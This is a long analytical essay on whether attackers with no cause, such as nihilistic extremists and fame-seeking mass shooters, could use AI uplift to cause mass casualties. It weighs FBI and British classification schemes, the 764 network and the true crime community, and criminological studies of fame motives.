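# Nihilistic, bored and fame-seeking attackers as a threat model for AI-enabled mass harm

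## What is the worry about attackers who have no cause?

Some people set out to kill strangers without trying to win anything for a nation, a religion or a political movement. Some of them write that they hate society or existence itself, some describe boredom, and others want the world to remember them. So far, one such person has been able to do only about as much harm as guns, knives, vehicles and home-made bombs allow. Since about 2000, a small number of technologists and philosophers have argued that this limit depends on attackers' lack of skill, and that new technology could remove it. They now focus mostly on artificial intelligence (AI), because a capable AI model might coach an unskilled person through work that once took a trained scientist. A further suspicion is that rich, highly automated societies will produce more such attackers because they leave people with less that they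 need to do.

### The terms

An ideology is a shared set of beliefs about what is wrong with society and what should replace it. It gives a violent follower an enemy and usually a reason to limit the destruction. The philosopher Émile P. Torres (2016) pointed out in *Who would destroy the world?* that the Irish Republican Army could not have reclaimed Northern Ireland by wrecking global society. The Islamic State, similarly, wanted a Middle East left to rule. An attacker with no ideology has no such stake in what is left afterwards.

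A lone actor plans and carries out an attack without an organisation's direction or help. Lone actors may or may not have an ideology, and some spend time online with people who celebrate earlier killers.

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Biological weapons get most of the attention in arguments about AI because an infectious agent spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task from using AI instead of other available tools, such as a search engine or a textbook. There is no uplift if the person would have failed either way, however alarming the AI's answers look. Misuse safeguards are measures that stop people from getting harmful help from AI. They include training a model to refuse, checking users' identities, monitoring accounts, and running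 a classifier, a separate model that reads prompts or answers and blocks or flags dangerous ones.

### Three meanings of nihilism

In philosophy, nihilism is the view that nothing has value, or that human life has no meaning. This view gives people no particular reason to kill, and they can hold it and live quietly. In everyday speech, the word often means a mood of emptiness in which nothing seems worth the effort. Someone in that mood may never have considered the philosophical view, and the mood alone tends to lead to inaction. Security agencies usually use the word to describe people who care enough about society to hate it and want it to collapse. The FBI has used the category "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) in this sense since 2025.

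A meaning-seeking nihilist is a person who finds no value in life or society and looks for significance in destruction. Mark Peden, in *Nihilistic and Apocalyptic Violent Extremism*, takes nihilism to be the belief that shared values have collapsed in a meaningless world, and describes an emotional logic in which destruction might "impose meaning on a meaningless world". The killing then works as a performance. The attacker chooses victims almost arbitrarily, wants to shock people and become notorious, and cares little about his own death or even welcomes it. Such a person may also be a fame-seeking attacker, meaning one who said or wrote that they wanted to become known through the attack.

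Peden bases this account on a cultural reading of recent attacks, including the 2024 stabbing of children in Southport, England, and the 2023 shooting at a Prague university. It is an interpretation that case files or interviews could still overturn. If it is right, it matters for the choice of weapon, because someone who wants significance has a reason to want a large and memorable attack, while someone who merely feels empty has little reason to take on months of difficult work.

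### How the argument took shape

Bill Joy's *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) was the first widely read statement of this worry. Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, noted that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely held information, and that chemical and biological weapons programmes had tended to be large undertakings. He expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to need neither large facilities nor scarce materials, so that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. Their products might also copy themselves, unlike bombs. He warned that the result would be "a surprising and terrible empowerment of extreme individuals". His forecast about biology has held up better than his forecast about nanotechnology, where he thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers" was quite likely within 20 years, and it did not come.

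Joy was thinking of a mathematician who killed three people with bombs in the United States between 1978 and 1995 and gravely injured one of Joy's friends. Joy remarked that it was lucky the man had not been a molecular biologist. The essay also quotes a passage by him about a future in which machines do all the work and life becomes so purposeless that people need psychological or biological engineering to bear it. Joy saw some merit in the reasoning, which is an early example of linking automation to a loss of meaning. But the people in that passage end up docile, like domestic animals, so the claim that purposeless lives lead people to kill strangers needs separate evidence.

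Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, complained that scholars of human extinction had studied dangerous tools closely but had hardly looked at the people who might use them. Torres called the combination of user and tool an "agent-tool coupling" and illustrated it with two imaginary worlds. A peaceful world full of weapons that could end the species is safer than a warlike world with only one. Torres then asked who would press a "doomsday button" if every person on Earth had one. To want extinction, a person would have to place no value on their own survival and also want everyone else dead, which rules out nearly all states and political terrorists.

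The remaining attackers include what Torres called idiosyncratic actors, people with private motives for destroying humanity or civilisation. Torres judged this arguably the type with the most potential members. The main example is the pair who attacked a Colorado high school in 1999, who Torres thought would plausibly have pressed the button. That guess is a stretch, because Torres also thought their deeper motive was revenge on bullies, and the thought experiment assumes that their hatred of schoolmates had widened into hatred of everyone. Another example is a Colorado man who demolished buildings with an armoured bulldozer in 2004 and, according to sympathetic residents, took care to hurt nobody. A category that includes both cases looks more like a list of people whose motives fit nowhere else than a psychological type. Torres published two longer catalogues of such agents in 2018, which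 the overview *Who shapes global risk* counts among the major early works on the subject.

Nick Bostrom considered the same people in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), but started from technology. Bostrom imagined that physics had turned out differently and anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Police could not watch everybody, so the few people who wanted to destroy cities would do so. Bostrom called these few the "apocalyptic residual", meaning actors who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Their motives might be ideological hatred, nihilistic destructiveness, revenge, extortion, delusion or just curiosity about what would happen.

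A technology that can destroy more in a single use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small, bulky nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead produce a disease able to kill billions in that time, Bostrom expected civilisation to last only a few years.

Bostrom argued that the residual exists because human character varies so much that, in a very large population, some people will choose any given action, however self-defeating. He thought it plausible that the residual exceeds one person in a million, but he offered no count, and the figure includes fanatics and extortionists as well as people with no cause. It therefore cannot be used to estimate how many nihilistic attackers there are.

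AI entered the argument as a substitute for a human expert, because a capable enough model could advise any determined user. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) observes that only a small share of the population has the expertise to develop a given chemical or biological weapon, and that even fewer people have both the expertise and the desire to do so. As a rough indication, Karnofsky cites congressional testimony that about 30,000 people could assemble an influenza virus from a published genome, and adds that others might put the number lower. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes people with the expertise and people with the desire as two populations with "little to no overlap", a somewhat stronger claim than Karnofsky's.

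In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expanded on the premise behind Joy's phrase about extreme individuals. Large-scale destruction takes both motive and ability, and Amodei wrote that the two "may even be negatively correlated". A person able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined character, a promising career and much to lose, and such people seldom want to kill at random. The "disturbed loner" who does want to kill lacks the discipline and the training. Amodei thinks AI would break this correlation by giving the loner the abilities of a trained virologist.

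Karnofsky and Amodei both describe a motive-ability gap, meaning that the people who want to kill very many people and the people able to do it have mostly been different people. Chance alone could explain this, because two rare traits seldom occur in the same person. If one person in a million had the motive, Karnofsky's 30,000 able people would be expected to include none of them. If chance is the whole explanation, doubling the number of able people roughly doubles the danger. But if Amodei is right that skilled people are less likely than others to have murderous intent, the newly able are on average a greater risk than the scientists who were able before, and the danger grows faster than the number of able people.

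Amodei supports the negative correlation between skill and motive with a character sketch, not statistics, and lists a few exceptions. They are Joy's mathematician, the biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the American anthrax letters of 2001, and the cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people. The mathematician was fighting modern technology and the cult had a religion, so at least two of the three had a cause. These cases show that motive and skill sometimes occur together, but they are weak evidence about people who believe in nothing.

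### Four claims that can come apart

The worry combines four claims: that there are many attackers without a cause, that affluence or automation increases their number, that some of them would choose mass-casualty weapons, and that AI makes them able to use such weapons. Any one of these could be true while the others are false. Only the second is unnecessary to the worry, because if the other three are true, the danger already exists with today's number of attackers, and affluence or automation affects only whether it grows.

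Researchers can look for evidence of whether there are many such attackers in court records, police files, databases of mass killings and the attackers' own writings. The answer depends heavily on where they draw the line between having no ideology and having a confused one. Counting only people who have attacked also misses those who would attack only if it were easier, who are the people Bostrom's argument is about. Including everyone who posts online that everyone should die would make the count too high, probably by a lot.

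The useful evidence on affluence and automation comes from comparing attack rates between richer and poorer places, or in one place over time, and from psychological studies of boredom and lack of purpose. Attacks of this kind are rare, so any trend is unsteady, and wealthy countries also differ in gun laws, news media and the quality of their records. No society has yet automated most of its work, so any forecast about a society that does must rely on analogies.

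Propensity is the chance that someone with violent intent chooses a given kind of weapon and persists with it. David Manheim, who works on long-term risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. The same puzzle arises here, because two explanations fit a history of few or no biological attacks by nihilists equally well. They may have wanted such weapons but been unable to make them, in which case AI changes a great deal. Or they may never have much wanted them, in which case AI changes little. Amodei calls this second possibility the best objection to the argument. Only evidence of what such people tried, planned or considered, such as the record of past plots and the plans attackers left behind, can show which explanation is right.

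The most direct evidence for the claim that AI makes them able would come from an experiment that Karnofsky describes as an ideal. Determined people with no deep expertise would try to produce a weapon, some with an AI model and some with only the internet and books, and researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment safely, so researchers use harmless laboratory tasks or written questions instead.

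History provides a second kind of evidence. State weapons programmes and past terrorist plots show that developing weapons is far from straightforward, according to a argument published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists against Joy's view that knowledge alone would be enough. Those cases predate AI that could answer questions during the work, and Amodei is worried about exactly that kind of interactive help over weeks or months. The experiments have a different limitation. Their participants are volunteers who have agreed to keep at a task, so a trial measures what a patient novice can do with AI, and the disturbed loner may not be patient.

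## Who counts as a nihilistic attacker, and how many are there?

Nobody counts the people who would kill strangers for no cause. The closest available measure is the number of cases that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) classifies as nihilistic violent extremism (NVE), which has grown quickly. But the category includes many people who have never planned a massacre, and it may exclude some who have.

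### What the FBI means by the term

In May 2026, FBI director Kash Patel gave a Senate subcommittee the bureau's definition of nihilistic violent extremism (NVE) in *Statement of Kash Patel* (2026). It covers threats or use of violence in pursuit of "political, social, or religious goals that derive primarily from a hatred of society" and from a desire to bring society down through indiscriminate chaos and destruction. Patel ranked nihilistic extremists alongside anarchists as the greatest domestic extremist threat. The category had gained importance quickly. His written testimony for a Senate hearing eight months earlier, *Statement of Kash Patel* (2025), does not discuss NVE, although he talked about it at the hearing.

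The FBI's definition covers only people with political, social or religious goals, which someone who finds no value in anything would not seem to have. The requirement probably comes from the FBI's general definition of domestic extremism, which also specifies political or social goals and which the new category had to fit under.

One way around the difficulty is to treat the collapse of society as the attacker's goal. Seamus Hughes, who tracks extremism cases at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, argued on a podcast of the national security publication Lawfare that overthrowing society in general is a political aim (Beck, Hughes and Ware, 2026, *I'm angry that I exist*). This definition fits a person who wants everything to fall apart. It fits less well for a teenager who shoots classmates to become famous and then die, because that teenager may not expect society to change at all. Read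 strictly, the definition excludes some people who kill for no cause, and it includes neo-Nazis who want to hasten a collapse so that they can build something in its place.

The label first appeared in court papers in March 2025, in a case that shows the second problem. Jacob Ware, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, told Lawfare that the case concerned someone who had killed his parents and meant to kill President Trump, hoping to start a race war. That is a fairly familiar cause, and Ware doubts that investigators were right to treat him as a nihilist when the FBI already had a category for racially motivated extremists.

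Officials used the term loosely for some months after that. According to Hughes, it could mean a member of an online child-exploitation group or someone who tried to burn down a Tesla dealership out of anger at Elon Musk. By March 2026 he thought the meaning had settled, and that the FBI mostly applied it to two online groupings, the so-called true crime community and the network known as 764 with its related groups.

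### 764 and the true crime community

The 764 network is a loose international group whose members coerce children online. Ware described it as a mixture of white supremacy, satanism and real nihilism with ritualised sexual exploitation. Members look for lonely or troubled young people on gaming or chat platforms, befriend them, and then use explicit images to blackmail them into self-harm and sometimes suicide. Members add the material they extract to a "lore book", which they use as a credential to move up to the next level of the group. The leaders may be only 17, and some perpetrators were themselves victims three or four years earlier.

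Ware thinks that 764 may be primarily a child-abuse problem and only secondarily a counterterrorism one. The motive is often not nihilism either. In a February 2026 advisory, summarised in IANS's *US* (2026), the FBI cautioned that some participants in these networks act for sexual gratification, some for status and some to belong. Most of them seem to want power over one victim at a time. This is horrifying, but it is very different from wanting to kill everyone in a city, and being good at manipulating a 13-year-old is not evidence of an interest in weapons.

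The true crime community is closer to the attackers whom Joy and Amodei worried about. Most people who enjoy true crime podcasts have nothing to do with this community. Its members celebrate school shooters and sometimes terrorists, and study how they became violent, chose their victims and carried out their attacks. A few go on to copy them, or try to beat their "high score", meaning the number of people they killed.

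Ware's four American examples are attacks on schools in Madison, Wisconsin (December 2024), Nashville (January 2025) and Evergreen, Colorado (September 2025), and on a Catholic church in Minneapolis (August 2025). All four attackers killed themselves. The Madison attacker has become a model for others in the community, second only to the pair who attacked a Colorado high school in 1999.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank that studies extremism, has made the most useful count. Ware reported that by October 2025 it had identified 16 attacks or plots inspired by the true crime community since the beginning of 2024, or about nine a year, all targeting schools. The total includes plots that were never carried out, and a plot can be anything from a stockpile of guns to a diary, so the number of people who came close to killing is probably smaller.

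Hughes thinks the attackers choose schools because they are of school age and know the buildings, and because a school shooting gets far more publicity than a shooting in a mall. Ware adds revenge as another reason. The attackers' individual histories are full of bullying, loneliness, romantic rejection and violence at home, and the attackers often write about punishing those who excluded them.

These attackers' writings are a poor guide to what they believe. Hughes said that many school shooters copy and paste an earlier attacker's manifesto, or put contradictory demands side by side, such as more gun rights and the confiscation of all guns. They do this partly as a joke on the public, so that the left and the right will each say the attacker belongs to the other. The Minneapolis attacker's guns carried both a call to kill Donald Trump and a neo-Nazi slogan about the Holocaust. An investigator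 who takes either message literally will misclassify the case. But it would also be a mistake to assume that contradictory slogans are always a joke, because some people sincerely hold muddled beliefs.

Counts can also depend on when a person is classified. Hughes thinks many of these young people start with violence and adopt an ideology later, the reverse of the traditional picture. On this account, they pick up the ideology as they move further into online spaces and come across neo-Nazi novels or Islamic State propaganda. The same boy could therefore count as having no ideology at 15 and as a neo-Nazi at 17, with little change in what he wants to do.

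### The FBI's figures

FBI officials have released figures piecemeal to Congress and reporters, using different units on different occasions. The earliest comes from an assistant director's interview for ABC News' *FBI has opened 250 investigations tied to violent online network '764'* (2025). Phillips's *FBI’s Patel confirms 1,700 domestic terrorism cases being investigated* reported Patel's spoken remarks to the Senate Judiciary Committee that September. The Washington Examiner's *FBI sees dramatic rise in ‘nihilistic violent extremism’ arrests this year* reported more of his figures, and *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), from the research centre NCITE, gives a count for December 2025. The newest figure comes from FBI deputy director Christopher Raia's testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee on 18 November 2026.

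| Date | Number | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | More than 250 | Investigations into 764 | ABC News |
| September 2025 | "A large chunk" of 1,700 | Domestic terrorism investigations | Phillips |
| 2025 | More than 300 | Cases related to 764 | Washington Examiner |
| December 2025 | More than 350 | Investigations into 764 and other NVE groups | NCITE |
| March 2026 | 425 | Active investigations, as Hughes recalled the figure | Beck and colleagues |
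| November 2026 | More than 1,474 | Pending NVE cases | IANS |

At face value, these figures mean that the caseload more than tripled between March and November 2026. But Raia also said that NVE cases had risen by about 85 per cent during the year, which is hard to reconcile with that increase. If the 85 per cent refers to pending cases, the FBI had about 800 at the start of 2026, more than twice NCITE's figure for December 2025. The most likely explanation is that the counts measure different things. The smaller numbers may cover only investigations into 764 and similar networks, and the largest may cover every case labelled NVE. A figure of about 800 would also fit Patel's "large chunk" in September 2025, as it is a little under half of the 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations. This is guesswork, and the FBI could settle the question by publishing one series with one definition.

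The percentages are even less informative. Patel told the Senate in September 2025 that the FBI had seen a 300 per cent increase in cases opened, or four times as many, compared with the same period of 2024. In written testimony in May 2026, he mentioned only a "steady increase" in new cases. The Washington Examiner quoted him as saying both that arrests were up by almost 500 per cent and that they had grown almost fivefold. These figures cannot both be exactly right, because a 500 per cent increase is a sixfold one. He also gave no starting number, so a fivefold increase could be from 10 arrests to 50 or from 100 to 500.

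Patel returned to the Senate in September 2026 and said that the FBI had stopped 1,100 people from committing terrorist attacks in 18 months, according to IANS's *FBI stopped 1,100 potential attackers* (2026). That total is for terrorism in general, and his examples included a plot inspired by the Islamic State, so it can't be used as a count of nihilistic attackers.

### How much of the rise is relabelling?

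Hughes thinks the rise in NVE cases has two causes. Online groups that want to cause as much chaos as possible have grown, and he has no doubt that the number of terrible cases is increasing. But he also sees an administration that hesitates to use the older term "domestic terrorism" and a bureau that is still working out what it is looking at, so cases that would once have been classified differently are now classified as NVE. He did not estimate how much each cause contributes.

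The arrest figures suggest that some earlier 764 arrests were not counted as NVE arrests. Besides the almost fivefold rise in NVE arrests, the Washington Examiner reported that most of the cases involved 764 and that arrests related to 764 had risen by 20 per cent. Suppose the FBI made 100 NVE arrests in 2025, 60 of them of people in 764. A 20 per cent rise means there were 50 such arrests the year before, but a fivefold rise means there were only 20 NVE arrests in total that year. At least 30 of the earlier 764 arrests must therefore have been classified as something else.

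The 100 and the 60 are invented, but any majority share for 764 leads to the same conclusion. The newspaper may have mixed up cases with arrests, or the percentages may cover different months, so I would not put much weight on the exact result. It does fit what Hughes says, and I would expect it because the NVE label did not appear in court papers until March 2025, so to make the comparison someone at the FBI had to decide afterwards which 2024 arrests would have qualified.

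More investigators also find more cases. The FBI has set up a dedicated unit that combines counterterrorism staff with specialists in crimes against children, and Hughes described local task forces forming separate squads for this work. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American charity that takes reports of abuse, has a count that does not depend on the FBI's labels. It told Hughes's centre that it had received about 2,000 reports involving 764 in a year, at least half of them from victims. This suggests that the abuse is widespread, but without earlier figures we can't tell much about whether it is growing.

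Very few of the prosecutions concern an attempt at mass killing. By March 2026 Hughes's centre had recorded 35 federal arrests connected with the 764 network over roughly a year, with a total of 160 charges. The great majority of the charges were for child exploitation, and a few were for cyberstalking. In one of the worst cases he described, a young man in California had allegedly planned a murder-suicide with a single victim.

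Charges can understate what a defendant intended, because prosecutors use whatever offences are available. There is no general federal charge of domestic terrorism, and NCITE notes that the United States, unlike Canada, had not listed 764 as a terrorist entity. Listing it would have given prosecutors more options. Court records also omit most people who carried out a massacre, because they tend to die in the attack and so are never tried. As a result, the prosecutions mainly involve 764, while the true crime community appears mainly in records of attacks.

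### The British approach

British officials were instead trying to decide what to do with worrying people whose beliefs nobody could classify. Prevent, the government's programme for steering people away from terrorism, came to use "mixed, unclear or unstable" for ideologies that combine several sources, make no sense to an outsider or keep changing. Peden uses nearly the same phrase for the belief systems behind much nihilistic violence. The Prevent label describes the state of a person's beliefs and, unlike the FBI's category, does not require a hatred of society. Another term, "violence-fixated individual", describes someone who is absorbed by extreme violence but has no settled ideology, and who may not belong in a counterterrorism programme.

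Officials did not always apply the terms they had. In *The Southport Inquiry*, a statement to Parliament in April 2026, Home Secretary Mahmood said that the teenager who later killed three girls in Southport had been referred to Prevent three times. Police should have passed him to Channel, the part of the programme where several agencies assess and manage a person's risk, but officials judged him unsuitable because he had no fixed ideology. That went against the guidance even then. Officials also looked at each referral separately, although together the referrals showed a growing danger.

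The law has a similar gap. Police can arrest someone who is preparing a terrorist attack long before it happens, but British law defines terrorism by the cause it serves. Mahmood said no offence covered planning an attack without an underlying ideology. Ordinary criminal law does not easily cover a lone planner, because conspiracy requires at least two people and attempted murder requires more than preparation, though such a person might still break other laws, such as those on weapons. Jonathan Hall, the independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, recommended a new offence to close the gap, and the government promised to introduce it when parliamentary time allowed.

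The new offence would go further than the American NVE category, because it would make ideology irrelevant to whether planning a massacre is a crime. NVE creates no crime of its own, and Ware sees it mainly as a tool for organising investigations.

Mahmood also said that a growing number of young men are fascinated by extreme violence, but gave no figure. Prevent referrals would not provide a good estimate, because teachers, police officers and social workers refer people they are worried about, and someone referred without an ideology may turn out to be a would-be killer, a child who watches gruesome videos or a person who needs a psychiatrist. The second phase of the Southport inquiry is examining how the state should identify and manage violence-fixated individuals, and should report in spring 2027.

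### Is the category a good one?

The main argument for this category is that no agency used to be clearly responsible for these people. Hughes described separate FBI teams that know the signs of Islamic State support, neo-Nazi number codes, and the slang of incels, men who blame women for their lack of sexual partners. An 18-year-old who borrows from all three may look unimportant to each team. Interviewing victims presents a similar problem, since an agent who can interview a 25-year-old about a car bomb has probably never learned to interview a traumatised six-year-old. With a shared label, somebody is responsible for the case and has staff and money to work on it. Hughes fears that without it the government would not pursue these networks vigorously enough.

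Critics see the term as a catch-all. Ware says that when it first appeared, many researchers suspected it would distract from white supremacist violence, and the race-war case gave them a reason to think so. Patel gave them another in May 2026, when he testified that anarchists and nihilists were the greatest domestic threat and did not mention racially motivated extremists. Raia did include racially motivated extremists among the principal threats that November. Hughes worries less about this than he once did, because he thinks the administration now openly accuses people of left-wing extremism when it wants to and doesn't need a vaguer term to do it.

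A more important objection here is that the label can conceal a motive. A boy who shoots the schoolmates who bullied him has a grievance, and calling him a nihilist may stop people from asking about it. The man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 believed that people should not be brought into existence, and the label can obscure that belief too. Academic versions of the category can be even broader. Peden pairs nihilistic violence with an "apocalyptic" type, in which the attacker hopes to awaken the public, and uses this type to classify the 2024 killing of a health insurance executive in New York, which most people would call a protest against an industry.

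Ware accepts much of this but still welcomes the term, as long as nobody treats it as a discovery. He thinks it names violence that Americans used to dismiss as meaningless, and wonders whether investigators would have applied it to the school massacres in Colorado in 1999, Virginia in 2007 and Connecticut in 2012. His position seems reasonable, because a rough category is much better than none for deciding who should handle a case. But the category works badly for counting people who kill without a cause, because it puts child abusers, race warriors and school shooters into one total.

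### What can be said about numbers

The FBI's 1,474 pending cases are far too many to use as an estimate of would-be mass killers. Some involve people who blackmail children, and an open investigation does not establish that its subject has done anything. The count also excludes people nobody has reported and those who have already died in an attack. It equals about four cases per million Americans, but this does not support Bostrom's one in a million, because hardly any of these cases is known to involve a wish to destroy civilisation.

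The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's 16 attacks and plots are a better starting point, because each involved an attack or a plan for one. They suggest that the true crime community produces around ten visible attempts a year, certainly not hundreds. Counting attackers from outside that community would raise the number. Excluding those who had a real ideology or a specific grievance would lower it, perhaps by a lot, given how often revenge appears in these cases.

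The count begins in 2024, so it cannot show a trend, and neither can the FBI's figures until the bureau decides on a consistent unit to count. Attackers without a cause may be becoming more common, or their number may have hardly changed since the 1990s and officials may have only recently started looking for them.

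## How many mass killers are after fame?

Most research on fame-seeking killers concerns mass shootings in the United States. Researchers find that about 7 to 15 per cent of American mass shooters wanted to become known through the attack, depending on how much evidence the researchers require. Among the deadliest attacks since 2010, the share may be over half. All these figures depend on what the attackers said or wrote, and on whether anybody published it.

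### How researchers identify the motive

*Fame-Seeking Rampage Shooters* (Lankford, 2016) seems to be the first study devoted to fame as a motive for these attacks. Lankford, a criminologist at the University of Alabama, counted attackers only if they had revealed a wish for fame in something they said or wrote. A suicide note, a theatrical attack or a biographer's opinion was not enough. He searched every note, manifesto and video he could find, as well as earlier studies, police reports and news stories, and found 24 such attackers between 1966 and 2015. Eighteen were in the United States, three in Germany, and one each in Australia, Finland and Norway.

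This is a convenience sample of whatever cases Lankford could find. It misses attackers who kept quiet about their motives, and his earlier work suggests that only about half of American rampage shooters explain themselves. It may also include a few people who weren't after fame. One is a boy who attacked his school in Mississippi in 1997 and wrote that his act was "not a cry for attention". Another is a school shooter in Finland in 2007 who hoped to start a revolution, which sounds more like a cause than a wish for celebrity.

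Silva and Greene-Colozzi (2019) used a looser rule to identify fame-seekers among American mass shooters from 1966 to 2018. Besides attackers' words, they accepted actions such as posting online just before or during an attack to benefit from the interest it would attract. Dolan (2019) reports in *Study finds fame-seeking mass shooters tend to receive more media attention* that they identified 45 fame-seekers and 263 other mass shooters.

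*Communication of Intent to Do Harm Preceding Mass Public Shootings* (Peterson, Erickson and colleagues, 2021) found far fewer fame-seekers, only 12 among 170 people who carried out public shootings that killed at least four victims between 1966 and 2019. Its coders relied on the attacker's declared motive and on later investigations, and treated missing information as a "no". *Fame through surprise* (Succar, Barak Ventura and colleagues, 2023) applied Silva and Greene-Colozzi's criteria to nearly the same set of attacks. It counted 27 fame-seekers up to the end of 2019, plus one in 2021, which shows that the choice of criteria alone can more than double the count.

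*Why Have Public Mass Shootings Become More Deadly?* (Lankford and Silver, 2020) covers only the 34 American shootings between 1966 and August 2019 that killed eight or more people. Lankford and Silver found explicit evidence that the attacker sought fame or attention in 25 per cent of those before 2010 and 56 per cent of those since. But they counted any public statement about the attack meant for a wide audience as evidence, so a racist who posted a manifesto to promote his cause would qualify. Social media has also made such statements much easier to publish, which could explain some of the rise.

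| Study | American cases examined | With a fame motive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lankford | 219 attackers | 18 | 8% |
| Silva and Greene-Colozzi | 308 attackers | 45 | 15% |
| Peterson and colleagues | 170 attackers | 12 | 7% |
| Succar and colleagues | 195 attackers | 28 | 14% |
| Lankford and Silver | 34 attacks with eight or more killed | 14 | 41% |

Even the broadest of these counts of attackers comes to 45 people in 53 years, or less than one a year on average.

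### Are fame-seekers younger and deadlier?

Lankford compared his 18 American fame-seekers with 201 other American rampage shooters drawn from New York police data. The fame-seekers were 20.4 years old on average, and the others were 34.5. The fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people and wounded 8.0, while the others killed 3.0 and wounded 3.9.

The age difference is probably real. Silva and Greene-Colozzi found a gap of about 15 years in a larger sample, although the two studies share many cases. Lankford's explanation is that young people care more about fame and have had less time to give up on it.

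The difference in deaths is less reliable. The 18 fame-seekers killed an average of 7.2 people each, or about 130 in total, but two attacks, in Virginia in 2007 and Connecticut in 2012, account for 59 of those deaths. The other 16 fame-seekers killed about 4.4 people each. Lankford also lists the two Colorado school attackers of 1999 separately. If he credited each of them with all 13 of their victims, counting those deaths only once lowers the average for those 16 to about 3.6, not much above the 3.0 for the attackers who weren't classed as fame-seekers.

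Estimates of the danger should include the worst attacks, because rare and very deadly attacks are what people are worried about. But the average for fame-seekers is high because a few of them killed a great many people, so it doesn't mean that a typical fame-seeker kills twice as many people as a typical mass shooter.

The evidence is also uneven, because police and journalists dig much further into the life of someone who killed 30 people than of someone who killed two. Researchers are therefore more likely to find a remark about fame from the deadlier attacker, which could make fame-seekers look deadlier than they are. But some of the 201 others probably wanted fame and never said so, which would make the two groups look more alike. The Connecticut attacker destroyed his computer before the attack, and Lankford thinks he did so partly for fame, because the attacker had written online that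 mystery about the Colorado attackers' motives had kept people interested in them.

### Fame and grievance usually come together

Fame looks like a minor motive compared with more ordinary ones. *Epidemiology of Mass Shootings in the United States* (Peterson, Densley and colleagues, 2024) lists employment or money problems as a motive for 32 per cent of mass shooters, conflicts with other people for 24 per cent and hate for 21 per cent. The U.S. Secret Service's *Mass Attacks in Public Spaces* (2023) covers 173 attacks from 2016 to 2020, most of them with guns. Half of those attackers were retaliating for perceived wrongs and 93 per cent had stresses such as divorce or unpaid bills, according to FOX 13 News' *Secret Service releases study that tracks five years of mass attacks*.

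Some of these people may also be seeking fame, so it would be wrong to subtract them and count whoever is left as the fame-seekers. In Lankford's account, the wish for fame grows out of grievance. Someone who feels ignored or mistreated, and who is often also depressed or paranoid, comes to believe that he deserves far more attention and that killing is the one sure way to get it. Silva and Greene-Colozzi's results fit this account. The fame-seekers they studied often saw themselves as victims and were more likely than other mass shooters to show signs of mental illness and suicidal tendencies.

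Individual cases show the same mixture. A boy who attacked his school in Alaska in 1997 at first planned only to kill himself, but decided to kill others after a friend told him it would make him famous. A man who killed six people in California in 2014 wrote that he was tired of being invisible and that "infamy is better than total obscurity". His desires for revenge and fame can't be neatly separated, because being noticed was part of the revenge.

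Wanting to die is common among mass shooters in general. In the 2021 study by Peterson and colleagues, 53 of the 170 attackers had been suicidal beforehand and another 68 intended to die in the attack. The role of mental illness is harder to interpret. The 2024 review reports that 71 per cent of mass shooters had some history or sign of it, but psychosis played a major part in only about 10 per cent of shootings and no part in about 70 per cent.

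Fame-seekers may also have a political cause. Lankford's list includes the far-right attacker who killed 77 people in Norway in 2011, and Succar and colleagues' list includes the 2019 attack on Hispanic shoppers in El Paso, Texas. So none of the totals in the table is a count of people who kill for no cause. The number who want fame and believe in nothing must be smaller, and nobody seems to have worked it out.

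### Is fame-seeking an American problem?

Eighteen of Lankford's 24 fame-seekers, or 75 per cent, attacked in the United States, although he estimates that the country has only about 31 per cent of the world's public mass shooters. He suggests that Americans value fame more than other people do. He cites a 2007 Pew Research Center survey in which 51 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 25 said becoming famous was among their generation's most important goals.

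The gap may come mostly from the choice of comparison. All six foreign fame-seekers attacked in rich countries, and a study cited in Peterson and colleagues' 2024 review puts the American share of mass shootings in developed countries at 73 per cent, close to the 75 per cent among fame-seekers. Lankford also started largely from American studies and police reports, so he was more likely to find American cases. Critics who count far more attacks abroad dispute the 31 per cent figure and put the American share of offenders at around 1 per cent.

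Differences in access to guns also distort the comparison. According to the Rockefeller Institute's *Public Mass Shootings Around the World*, China had three public mass shootings between 2000 and 2022 and Japan had none. Anyone there who wanted to become famous by killing strangers probably used a knife, a vehicle or fire, and so would not appear in a study of shooters.

Jason Silva and Lankford later compared American and foreign fame-seeking mass shooters who attacked between April 1999 and June 2022. The two groups were similar. Both were younger than other mass shooters, chose schools more often and killed more people. The foreign attackers seemed to take more inspiration from American mass shooters than from those from all other countries combined. This suggests that the United States is an important source of role models, whether or not Americans are especially keen on fame.

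### Lankford's predictions ten years on

In 2016, Lankford predicted that the number of fame-seeking shooters would grow, and that they would try to kill more people than earlier attackers had and find new ways to get attention.

The number of mass killers seeking fame has probably grown. Succar and colleagues list five fame-seeking shootings in the United States from 1996 to 2005, ten from 2006 to 2015, and nine in just over five years, from 2016 to April 2021. The rise was not steady, however, as eight of those nine took place before September 2019. The pandemic then emptied many public places. In Silva and Lankford's data, both the number of fame-seekers and their share of all mass shooters also rose.

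The newest evidence suggests the same but includes no comparable count. The research organisation CNA (2026) wrote in August that attackers increasingly come from online communities preoccupied with fame and earlier killers. The true crime community fits that description, but most of its members' recent attacks killed fewer than four people, so they would not appear in the main databases.

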